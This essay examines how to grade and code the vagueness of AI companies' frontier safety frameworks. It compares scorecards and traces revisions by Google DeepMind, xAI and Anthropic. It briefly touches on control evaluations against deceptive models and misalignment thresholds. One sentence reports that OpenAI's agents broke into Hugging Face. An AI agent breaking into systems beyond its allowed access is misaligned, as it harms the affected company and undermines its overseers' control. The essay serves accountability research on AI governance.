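| Anthropic | B- | The most detailed definitions, thresholds and threat models, with outside reviews, but a weaker promise to pause |
| OpenAI | C+ | Leadership can override the internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C | Sound use of RAND's security levels, but no clear decision-maker and no audit |
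| Meta | C- | Strong threat modelling, but weak on chemical and biological risks, with undisclosed thresholds |
| xAI | D | Some useful thresholds, but nobody with defined authority to act on them |
| Z.ai | D- | No framework, but a dedicated safety team |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No framework, but a dedicated safety team |
| DeepSeek | F | No framework |
| Mistral | F | No framework |

On the panel's scale, a C is a basic framework without clear thresholds or governance detail, and a D is a weak one with "vague risk identification and mitigations" and poorly defined governance. The scale therefore grades vagueness only together with other faults, so a framework with vague thresholds and excellent governance doesn't fit any of the descriptions well.

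### What outsiders can't calculate

The Institute publishes the average for each domain only as a letter. It keeps individual grades confidential, and its account of the method doesn't include the number of experts who graded each domain.

Each letter also covers a range of averages. The Institute seems to round down, because it gave Anthropic a C+ (2.3) for an overall score of 2.66, which is closer to a B- (2.7). If it rounds domain grades down too, Anthropic's framework averaged at least 2.7 but less than 3.0, and OpenAI's averaged at least 2.3 but less than 2.7. The gap between them could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.7. Inconsistent rounding may explain why the Index lists OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

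Without the individual grades, nobody outside the Institute can calculate Krippendorff's alpha or any other measure of agreement. An average of 2.0 could come from four experts who each gave a C, or from two who gave an A and two who gave an F. In the second case, readers would want to know what the experts disagreed about. Outsiders also can't check whether one harsh expert determined a company's rank, or use the kind of model described earlier to adjust for how strictly each expert grades.

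They can't put a margin of error on the grades either. Suppose five experts graded a framework and their grades had a standard deviation of 0.7, or about two steps on the scale. The standard error of the average would be 0.7/√5, or about 0.3, which is one step. Comparisons between companies may be more precise than this, because a strict expert probably marks every company down, but calculating how much more precise would also require the individual grades.

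A company's grade could also have changed between editions partly because the panel changed. Robert Trager, a specialist in international governance, joined it for this edition.

The case for confidentiality is reasonable, since AI safety is a small field and experts may grade more frankly if companies that might fund or employ their students can't see who gave which grade. But the Institute could protect the experts and still publish the number of graders, the highest and lowest grades, and a measure of agreement for each domain.

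### The case for leaving the weights to experts

When a scorecard uses fixed weights, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, even when neither works without the other. xAI has numerical thresholds but, according to the reviewers, no defined authority to act on them, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI still gets marks for the thresholds on a checklist, while an expert can decide that they are worth very little until someone is responsible for enforcing them.

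Alaga and colleagues make a similar point about their rubric for grading safety frameworks. They would not praise a framework that got an F on the two criteria for whether it would work and an A on everything else. They suggest that anyone who wants an overall grade could multiply scores instead of adding them. Suppose one framework scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 in three categories, and another scores 0.6 in all three. The first has the higher average (0.63 against 0.60) but the lower product (0.08 against 0.22).

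Their example formula also multiplies each category's score by a weight. These weights would not change the ranking, because every framework's product would be multiplied by the same number. A researcher who wanted one category to count more would have to raise its score to a higher power.

Experts can also respond to problems that aren't on the checklist. But their weights are invisible and may change from one company to the next. An expert who admires a company's research could unconsciously give less weight to its weakest area. The Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose weights and keeping the grading consistent.

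The choice of experts also matters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share significant concerns about advanced AI. A shared outlook could lower every company's grade without changing the ranking, or it could change the ranking if, for example, most panelists cared more about promises to pause than other experts would.

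Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-source developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. This complaint may have merit in other domains, but it is a weak response to an F for having no framework. Meta has released open models and still published a framework, and Mistral promised in Seoul to publish one.

### How two companies without frameworks got a D-

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, although the Future of Life Institute says neither has a published framework. On the panel's scale, "no credible framework" is an F.

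The Index says that companies without frameworks got some credit for signing outside commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". This credit can't explain the difference in grades, because Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all signed the same commitments, published by a Chinese government research institute, and DeepSeek still got an F. Z.ai and Mistral also made the same promise in Seoul, and according to Stelling and colleagues, neither has kept it.

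The Index attributes the extra credit to dedicated safety teams and says that Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, so the panel was grading more than text. Z.ai's entry in the grading sheets lists a "Safety Center" with at least ten technical staff. Alibaba's entry in the same row is "Not applicable", so its credit probably came from other evidence, perhaps the two layers of safety teams that the Index praises elsewhere.

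This is defensible, because ten people working on safety may protect the public better than a document nobody enforces. But the Index defines the domain as an evaluation of published frameworks, and a reader who sees a D- will assume there is a weak framework to read. xAI, which has published a framework, is graded only one step higher.

Because the experts' individual grades are confidential, the D- is harder to interpret. If three experts graded Z.ai, all three might have departed from the scale and given it a D-. Or two might have followed the scale and given an F while only the third departed from it and gave a C+, which would average 0.77 and also round down to a D-.

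A researcher studying vagueness should leave these companies out, or list them separately as having no framework, because there is no wording to judge.

### The 2024 rubric

Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published their rubric when only four companies had frameworks. It has seven criteria and 21 indicators, with two to four indicators per criterion.

| Criterion | Question | Example of an indicator |
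|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Evidence that the planned measures work |
| Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? | Safety margins |
| Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | Enough money, time and talent |
| Compliance | Is the company likely to follow it? | Staff with clear responsibility |
| Empowerment | Can the people responsible do their job? | Freedom from interference by product teams |
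| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Clear wording |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties examine it? | Audits of how the company applies it |

Under the rubric, graders assess vagueness as part of transparency. They penalise imprecise wording because two people could interpret the same commitment differently. They also assess whether a framework is complete enough for a third party to implement it independently. This second test is useful for coders, and Amazon's promise of "appropriate safeguards" would fail it.

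The transparency grade still combines vagueness with omission, since one of its indicators covers clear wording and another covers missing information. To separate the two, a researcher would need to grade those indicators individually. Alaga and colleagues advise against grading all 21 indicators in most cases because it takes too long, but grading these two would not add much work.

Graders need evidence from outside the framework to score most of the other criteria. A developer can promise in its framework that a safety team will be independent, but graders can't tell from the text whether the product team interferes.

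### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric, including surveys and audits. In a survey, independent experts grade each criterion alone and can explain their grades. In an audit, the graders also see confidential documents and interview staff. Audits provide the best evidence on whether a company has the resources and incentives to follow its framework, but they are slow and depend on the company's cooperation.

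A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. Experts first grade alone and give reasons. The organisers then show them the combined results and anonymous summaries of one another's reasons, and the experts can change their grades. In the version Alaga and colleagues propose, the experts also discuss the results in a workshop before they grade again. The organisers can repeat the process until the experts agree.

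This resembles consensus coding in which the organisers keep the grades from before the discussion, so they can still calculate reliability. The usual danger in a workshop is that participants will defer to the most prominent expert. Organisers could reduce this danger by holding the discussion anonymously and in writing, as many Delphi studies do.

The Index is closest to the survey method, but it has fewer graders and publishes less. Alaga and colleagues would prefer more than 20 participants, though they admit there may not be enough qualified people with the time. They also suggest that a report could include the variance of the grades and the graders' main uncertainties.

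"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" questions whether graders can reliably tell its six grades apart, especially in the middle. A framework gets a C if the effort behind it is "just short of commensurate with the stakes", a D if it is "not commensurate" and an E if it is "clearly not commensurate". Two careful experts could easily choose different grades from these descriptions. The problem is worse in the AI Safety Index, which has 13 grades, counting pluses and minuses, but describes only five, so experts must decide for themselves how a C+ differs from a B-.

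A pilot could show how many grades experts can use consistently. If they often disagree on whether to give a C or a D, but rarely on whether to give a B or a D, the researcher could merge C and D. The scale would lose only a distinction that the experts didn't make reliably.

It is unclear whether anyone has applied the rubric to a real framework. The paper grades only five invented ones. Stelling and colleagues describe the rubric as proposed but not applied, and present their own study as filling that gap, though it uses different criteria. They expect that a framework with high scores on their 65 criteria would also do well on the rubric. A survey of even a few experts could test that.

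### Meta and Google DeepMind on three scorecards

The three scorecards disagree most visibly about Meta and Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch is a website where Zach Stein-Perlman rates AI companies' safety practices, most recently in September 2025. The table gives AI Lab Watch's scores as Stelling and colleagues report them.

| | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | Index, overall | Index, frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
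| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | D+ (1.32) | C- |

Much of the disagreement comes from which documents each scorecard includes. SaferAI assesses only frameworks, while the other two also count evidence such as safety research and reports on individual models, which Google DeepMind publishes a lot of. In the Index, Google DeepMind leads Meta by only one step each on frameworks and governance, but by two on existential safety, three on risk assessment, and four each on current harms and information sharing. On frameworks alone, SaferAI and the Index both put the two companies close together, but in opposite orders.

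Even the two sets of framework grades cover different texts. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and left out its separate compliance framework. The Index's sheets use version 3.2 and include the compliance framework, which defines large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Those figures match the definition in California's law, so Anthropic may not have chosen them itself. For Meta, the sheets include a version from April 2026 that adds loss of control as a risk domain. For xAI, they cite the August 2025 framework, although xAI had issued the December version with the MASK limit six months before the Index stopped collecting evidence. The Index also mentions a July 2026 update to SaferAI's ratings, so the 21% and 20% may no longer be SaferAI's latest scores.

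**The criteria** also differ. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's narrow lead to its more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release, and to Google DeepMind's greater use of phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A scorecard based on how much safety research a company has published would capture neither difference. They conclude that the assessments complement rather than contradict each other. That is fair for the overall scores, but the two framework grades are supposed to measure nearly the same thing.

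SaferAI's published scores allow a direct test of **the weights**. Meta leads Google DeepMind by 1 point on risk identification, 6 on risk analysis and 3 on governance, while Google DeepMind leads by 7 on risk treatment. With equal weights, Meta is ahead by (1 + 6 + 3 − 7)/4, or about 0.75 points. If risk treatment has the weight *w* and the other three dimensions share the rest equally, Meta's lead is:

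10 × (1 − *w*)/3 − 7*w*

The lead disappears when *w* is about 0.32. An expert who gave safeguards a third of the total weight, instead of a quarter, would therefore rank Google DeepMind first without changing any score. The published scores are rounded, so the exact value could be somewhat higher or lower.

**Coder judgement** could have the same effect. Meta would probably fall behind Google DeepMind if SaferAI had given both companies the same score for risk tolerance, as the earlier comparison showed. Nobody can run such a test on the Index. An expert who gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C- may have rated Google DeepMind's safeguards higher than SaferAI did, or may have agreed with SaferAI on every criterion but given safeguards more weight.

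The Institute could separate these explanations by asking each expert to grade the four framework indicators before giving a domain grade. It could then use each expert's grades for nine companies to estimate roughly how much weight that expert gave each indicator. To isolate coder judgement, two teams would have to score the same framework versions on the same criteria without seeing each other's scores.

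### Why agreement between SaferAI and the Index is weak confirmation

Five developers appear on both SaferAI's list and the Index's list of companies with frameworks. Among these five, both lists rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last, and differ only on the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Two unrelated rankings of five companies would match at least this closely in 5 of the 120 possible orderings, or about 4% of the time.

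But the rankings are related, because the Index takes its framework indicators from SaferAI, which also gave the Institute its underlying evidence. If SaferAI overlooked a footnote or left an important topic off its list, the Index's experts could easily have missed it too. The Index is more than a copy, since the experts did their own grading and the sheets include newer texts. Still, its agreement with SaferAI mainly shows that other people drew similar conclusions from much the same material.

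If the errors in two scores have the same typical size and a correlation of *r*, averaging the scores gives an error variance (1 + *r*)/2 times that of one score. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are independent (*r* = 0), but removes only 10% of it when *r* = 0.8. Nobody knows the correlation between SaferAI's errors and the panel's, but the shared criteria and evidence probably make it well above zero.

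AI Lab Watch isn't fully independent of the Index either. The Institute uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research as evidence in the existential safety domain, which counts towards the overall grade. Both scorecards place Google DeepMind above Meta overall, perhaps partly because both rely on that list.

Disagreement between SaferAI and the Index can be more informative than agreement. When two groups start from similar evidence and reach different conclusions, the cause is more likely to be the framework versions, the weights or the graders' judgement, and a researcher can check each of these. Stronger confirmation would require a new team to choose its own criteria and find its own passages in the same versions. The 2024 rubric would be a good starting point because its criteria are organised differently from SaferAI's.

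## Comparing successive versions of the same framework

Comparing Google DeepMind's framework with its own previous version, instead of with Meta's, avoids most of the differences between companies. The company's business has hardly changed in the few months between versions, and many of the same people may have worked on both, so new wording is more likely to reflect a decision about the promise itself.

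The comparison also cancels some coding errors. If a coder's error on each version has a standard deviation of σ, and the two errors have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the error in the difference is:

2σ²(1 − *r*)

A coder who reads "approximately" too generously in one version will probably do the same in the other, so the correlation between the errors, *r*, is high and most of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the difference has twice the error variance of a single score. It therefore helps to have the same person judge both wordings side by side.

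In side-by-side coding, a coder who knows which text is newer and has heard that developers are weakening their promises will tend to find weakening. Someone else should therefore remove the dates and version numbers and randomise which wording comes first. The coder then records which wording is vaguer, and the researcher checks afterwards whether it was the older one. Coders who know the documents well will still recognise the newer version, for example because they remember that Google DeepMind changed the heading "deceptive alignment" to "misalignment" in 2025.

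### Matching the commitments

The researcher numbers the commitments in each version and pairs those that cover the same action on the same occasion. Two people should do this separately before anyone codes the wording. Suppose one proposes 30 pairs and the other 28, with 24 in common. Together they have proposed 34 different pairs, so the overlap is 24/34, or 71%. A low overlap usually means that the developer has reorganised its text so heavily that the results will depend on how the commitments are paired.

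If a matcher fails to recognise a promise that was reworded to be vaguer, it gets counted as one deletion and one addition. A study with poor matching will therefore report too many deletions and too few promises that became vaguer.

For each pair, coders answer the six questions about both wordings and record what changed:

- *Firmer*: the new wording settles more cases or gives the developer less discretion.
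- *Unchanged*: an outsider would judge realistic cases the same way under both wordings.
- *Vaguer*: the new wording settles fewer cases.
- *Looser*: the action is as clear as before, but the developer has more freedom not to take it.
- *Dropped*: the old commitment has no counterpart in the new version.
- *New*: the new commitment has no counterpart in the old version.

A newer version can be firmer than the older one on one question and vaguer on another, and coders should record both changes. Before marking anything as dropped, they should check whether the developer has moved it to another published document.

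Deletions need their own count because they distort any overall score. Suppose 16 of a framework's 40 commitments are vague, or 40%, and the developer doesn't reword any of the commitments it keeps. If it deletes six of the vague ones, the share falls to 10 of 34, or 29%. If it instead adds five commitments, four of them vague, the share rises to 20 of 45, or 44%.

The researcher should also work from the developer's own files, because AGORA's archived copy of version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework may omit footnotes and tables, where the company put its thresholds.

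### Google DeepMind's version 3.0

Stelling and colleagues could track two revisions because Google DeepMind and xAI each issued a new version of its framework during the assessment. They list the changes that lowered each company's scores and the criteria affected, but not the number of points lost.

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) in February 2025 and version 3.0 that September. The table gives codes for eight subjects, based on the original texts. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the developer has reduced a model's risks to an appropriate level.

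| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for faster AI research | Progress accelerates "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | Progress accelerates "from historical rates" | Vaguer |
| Threshold for help with cyberattacks | Costs fall by "an order of magnitude or more" | "Sufficient uplift" | Vaguer |
| Updating a safety case | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" | Looser |
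| Who approves a response plan | Bodies "such as" three named councils | No statement | Dropped |
| Who approves a safety case | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | "The appropriate governance function" | Unchanged |
| Revising the framework | Review "periodically" | Update "at least once a year" | Firmer |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | An exploratory threshold | New |
| Dependence on other developers | Adoption of the protocols "may depend" on what others do | No such general condition | Firmer |

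Google DeepMind's scores fell on four criteria: defining a risk tolerance, defining the thresholds for risk indicators, monitoring whether safeguards still work, and having people who advise and challenge management.

The research threshold is the clearest example of vaguer wording. Both versions use the phrase "substantially accelerating", but readers of version 2.0 knew that doubling the rate of progress would count and which years to compare. Whether progress counts as substantial acceleration now depends on which years a reader treats as historical. If progress in 2025 ran at 1.5 times the 2020–2024 rate, a year at double the 2020–2024 rate would be only a third faster than 2025.

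Coders need a rule for whether deleting an example counts as a material change. Zhu's codebook treats examples as illustrations, so deleting "e.g. 2x" might not count under it. A study of vagueness should count it, because an example can settle cases that the general wording leaves open. Losing the dates counts under either rule.

In the same sentence, Google DeepMind replaced "can or has been used" with "has been used". This weakens the threshold, since a model that could speed up research no longer reaches it until someone has used the model that way. But the threshold is also easier to check, because past use is a matter of record. The CBRN threshold changed in the opposite direction, from covering a "low-resourced" attacker and a "mass casualty event" to covering "low to medium resourced actors" and harm "at severe scale". It now applies to more attackers, in vaguer terms.

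According to Stelling and colleagues, the company replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", but in the originals these phrases belong to different commitments. The councils were examples of bodies that would approve response plans, and in version 3.0 nobody has that task. The "governance function" approves safety cases, and version 2.0 was just as vague about who would do so. That commitment became broader, because it used to apply only to general public releases and now covers all external deployments, as well as large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research. Despite this mismatch, the lower score is reasonable, because the company did become less open about who decides.

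Stelling and colleagues also put quotation marks around a phrase about using "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" to justify deployment, but those words aren't in version 3.0. The substance is roughly right, since Google DeepMind says that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, the marginal risk from its own release "is likely low". But version 2.0 already let the company lower its security levels by comparison with other models, and it also had a much wider excuse (last row of the table), which Google DeepMind removed when it added this narrower one.

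Checking the originals also corrects the wording used in the earlier coding of the promise to inform governments. METR's excerpt has the version 2.0 wording, "where it will facilitate the development of safe AI", while version 3.0 has "where it will facilitate safety of frontier AI". The codes stay the same, so the pair counts as unchanged.

### Changes that a search for weakening leaves out

Stelling and colleagues list only weakenings for the two companies. This is understandable, since they were illustrating a finding about weakened commitments. They also re-scored the affected criteria after each revision, so some improvements may have raised scores. But the list omits the yearly update, the manipulation threshold and the wider review of safety cases. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced the revision, gave the opposite impression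 by describing it as "expanding our risk domains and refining our risk assessment process".

The list also misses some changes that weaken a framework. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said that developers "should" use control evaluations to test their safeguards against deceptive models. Version 3.0 drops this recommendation, and the company calls its whole section on misalignment "illustrative only". The company also removed a sentence saying that a response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". That sentence left so much to the company's discretion that a count of loose wording would treat its removal as an improvement.

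Judging the general direction of a revision requires a count of all the changes, because finding several weakened commitments is little evidence of an overall trend. If a developer changes ten commitments, each equally likely to become firmer or weaker, at least five will become weaker about 62% of the time, even though the revision has no overall tendency.

### xAI's August 2025 version

xAI (2025) published its February text as a draft for future models that it hadn't begun to develop. xAI applied the August version to its existing models, which is a firmer commitment in itself.

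In the draft, xAI said that if there were an imminent threat of serious harm, it "would" notify law enforcement "immediately", cut off the accounts involved, temporarily shut down the system if necessary and review the event afterwards. In August it said only that it "may" do each of these things. It also dropped a promise that outside experts would test its safeguards by attacking them.

Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores on five criteria:

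- outside verification of safeguards against misuse
- outside replication of evaluations
- the involvement of external auditors
- procedures for escalating an incident
- sharing information with other organisations

The paper labels the auditing criterion 4.3.1 but elsewhere uses that number for internal audits, so anyone who reuses the data should check which score fell.

xAI changed "would" to "may" in August, but the February draft was less firm than "would" implies, because it introduced the four steps as ones xAI would "potentially" take. The draft also already used "may" for publishing information and for giving outside testers unredacted documents, so the August wording on those two points is only slightly looser.

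A search for new uses of "may" would also find a change that isn't a weakening. xAI wrote in the draft that it "will allow" some trusted users to get answers to dangerous requests, and in August that it "may selectively allow" this. The new wording makes an exception to the safeguards less certain, though xAI also widened the exception by adding large enterprise customers to its examples of trusted users. A coder has to check what the verb applies to before deciding whether the change weakens anything.

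xAI's numerical thresholds became firmer in some places and disappeared in others. The draft had eleven placeholders, such as "X%", each with an example. In August, xAI turned one of them into a fixed limit, the one on MASK, and dropped the other ten. It added a new limit, requiring models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Stelling and colleagues say that xAI removed specific capability thresholds, which is true of the example figures, though xAI had said it would set the actual thresholds for misuse in a later version.

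Their list omits one serious loosening. In the draft, safeguards were "adequate only if" the model's results were within the stated thresholds. In August, xAI wrote that the need for certain safeguards "may depend on how a model performs on relevant benchmarks".

The MASK limit also shows that a specific promise can be a poor one. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an AI Lab Watch blog post published soon after the August release, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If so, xAI set a precise limit on the wrong thing, but a coder should still mark the threshold as firmer.

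### Anthropic's version 3 and the difference between weaker and vaguer

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, is harder to code. Stelling and colleagues report that Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments, promises to stop work even if competitors carried on. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute has since advised Anthropic to reverse part of the revision.

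This made the policy weaker, but whether it also made it vaguer depends on the new wording. Consider three invented promises:

1. We will stop training if a model scores above 50% on a named test.
2. We will stop training if a model scores above 50% on that test and no competitor has released a model that does.
3. We will stop training if the risk becomes unacceptable.

The second promise is weaker than the first because the company has to stop in fewer cases, but an outsider could check either one. The third could be the strongest, depending on what the company finds unacceptable, but nobody can say in advance. A researcher who wants to measure strength as well as vagueness needs a separate column for how much a promise requires of the company, with the codes *stronger*, *the same* and *weaker*.

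If version 3 has a conditional pause where version 2.2 had an unconditional one, coders should pair the two passages and mark the demand as weaker. Whether they also mark the trigger as vaguer depends on how the policy defines a "significant" lead. A lead of six months on a named benchmark would be fairly clear, but "significant" alone would not. Coders should judge this from the policy itself, because a journalist's summary may be vaguer.

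They also need to read the old version closely. Version 2.2 was already more conditional than the word "unilateral" suggests, because of the footnote on competitors described earlier.

According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Anthropic has also committed to publishing Risk Reports and to seeking outside review of them under certain conditions. Coders should mark these commitments as new and not treat them as offsetting the dropped commitment to pause. Counting one deletion and two additions would make the policy look firmer, even though reporting on a risk is no substitute for pausing.

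Stelling and colleagues judged that Anthropic explained its changes at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind. Published reasons help readers judge whether a company has learned something or given in to pressure. They don't make a commitment clearer or stronger, so they belong in a separate column too. These explanations can be brief. Google DeepMind used footnotes in version 2.0 to explain why it had changed its process for deploying models and why it no longer treated autonomy as a separate risk. Its list of past changes in version 3.0 gives only the dates of earlier versions.

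### When a developer has two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a compliance document separate from their main framework. When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said its main policy would remain voluntary, according to TensorFeed, a technology news site. OpenAI's equivalent is the Frontier Governance Framework. Google DeepMind still has one document. The commentary on version 3.1 welcomes this on the grounds that separate documents are unnecessary.

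Researchers have handled the overlap in different ways. Stelling and colleagues left out Anthropic's compliance document, while the AI Safety Index included it. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares OpenAI's two frameworks as separate texts.

Each choice can make it look as if a change occurred when it didn't. Anthropic's compliance document puts numbers on large-scale harm, so a researcher who combined the two documents would conclude that the company's risk tolerance became more specific in December 2025, although its main policy hadn't changed. A researcher who read only the main policy would make the opposite mistake if Anthropic moved a commitment to the compliance document, because the commitment would appear to have been deleted.

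It is safest to code each document separately and record where every commitment appears. If the same promise appears in both documents with different wording, coders keep both codes. If a promise moves from one document to the other, they mark it as *moved* and compare the two wordings as they would any other pair. The researcher can then report results for the main framework alone and for both documents together. If the two results differ, much of the apparent change comes from where the developer put its promises.

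A column for each document's legal status is also useful. A promise may become firmer in a document that a state can enforce and looser in a voluntary one. An average of the two could show no change, even though the developer's legal position had changed a good deal.

### Versions since early 2026

In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google DeepMind added thresholds for "significant" harm below its existing thresholds for "severe" harm. It also raised the security standard for models that reach a misuse threshold, adding measures such as background checks and teams that look for insider threats. The commentary on that version considers it an improvement overall but, like the AI Safety Index, finds the difference between the two levels of harm unclear. Coders would mark the security commitment as firmer, the thresholds as new, and the wording of at least one new threshold as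 vague. They should not count the new thresholds as evidence that any existing promise became vaguer.

xAI renamed its framework in December 2025 and issued another version on 30 June 2026. The newest text refers to terms from the EU's Code of Practice, but xAI still sorts model behaviours into the same three groups in nearly the same words as in August 2025. Text-comparison software can find such passages quickly and leave the coders more time for those that changed. Anthropic's version 3.4 followed in July. OpenAI announced in August, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. When coding the new text, researchers should use the April 2025 version as the baseline and also check the Frontier Governance Framework for commitments that have moved.

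In the study described at the start, Zhu tried to trace commitments systematically through all these revisions. Language models did much of the coding, so a useful next step would be for two people to code a sample of the pairs without knowing which wording came first.

### Whether the law made frameworks vaguer

The two revisions that Stelling and colleagues documented came before California's law took effect in January 2026, so they can't show that the threat of fines has made developers write more vaguely. At most, they could show that the companies were preparing for the law.

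Other explanations also fit the timing. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, a month before it dropped its example thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues note that the model exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. xAI may have dropped the thresholds because Grok 4 would have crossed them. Competition also increased over the same period, and developers learned more about which tests work. Any of these could have led a company to loosen its wording even if no legislature had acted.

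The usual way to separate a law's effect from everything else is to compare companies that it covers with similar ones that it doesn't:

effect = (change in covered companies) − (change in other companies)

For safety frameworks, the second term is missing. The developers that revise most often are large ones that the new laws target. Smaller developers such as Magic and Cohere may be exempt from some of the duties, but each has published only one version, so there is no change to measure. A sign test on the seven developers with more than one version would also be weak evidence, for the reasons given earlier.

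Legal duties can also make a framework more specific. Google DeepMind's promise of a yearly update, for example, closely follows the EU code. The same law could therefore make deadlines clearer while encouraging companies to keep their thresholds vague, and an overall score could hide both effects.

A comparison within each framework would help a little. The researcher could sort commitments by whether the law requires the developer to address the topic, then compare how the two groups changed. Suppose the vague share rises from 40% to 50% on required topics and from 40% to 48% on the rest. The share rose only 2 percentage points more on required topics, so the law appears to explain much less than the full 10-point rise. But lawyers who become cautious about required topics will probably become cautious about the others too, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it is.

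New York's RAISE Act may offer another opportunity. According to METR, it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires more detailed frameworks than California's law. Researchers will still lack a good comparison group, but they can code the current versions before the law takes effect and before anyone knows how the new ones will turn out.
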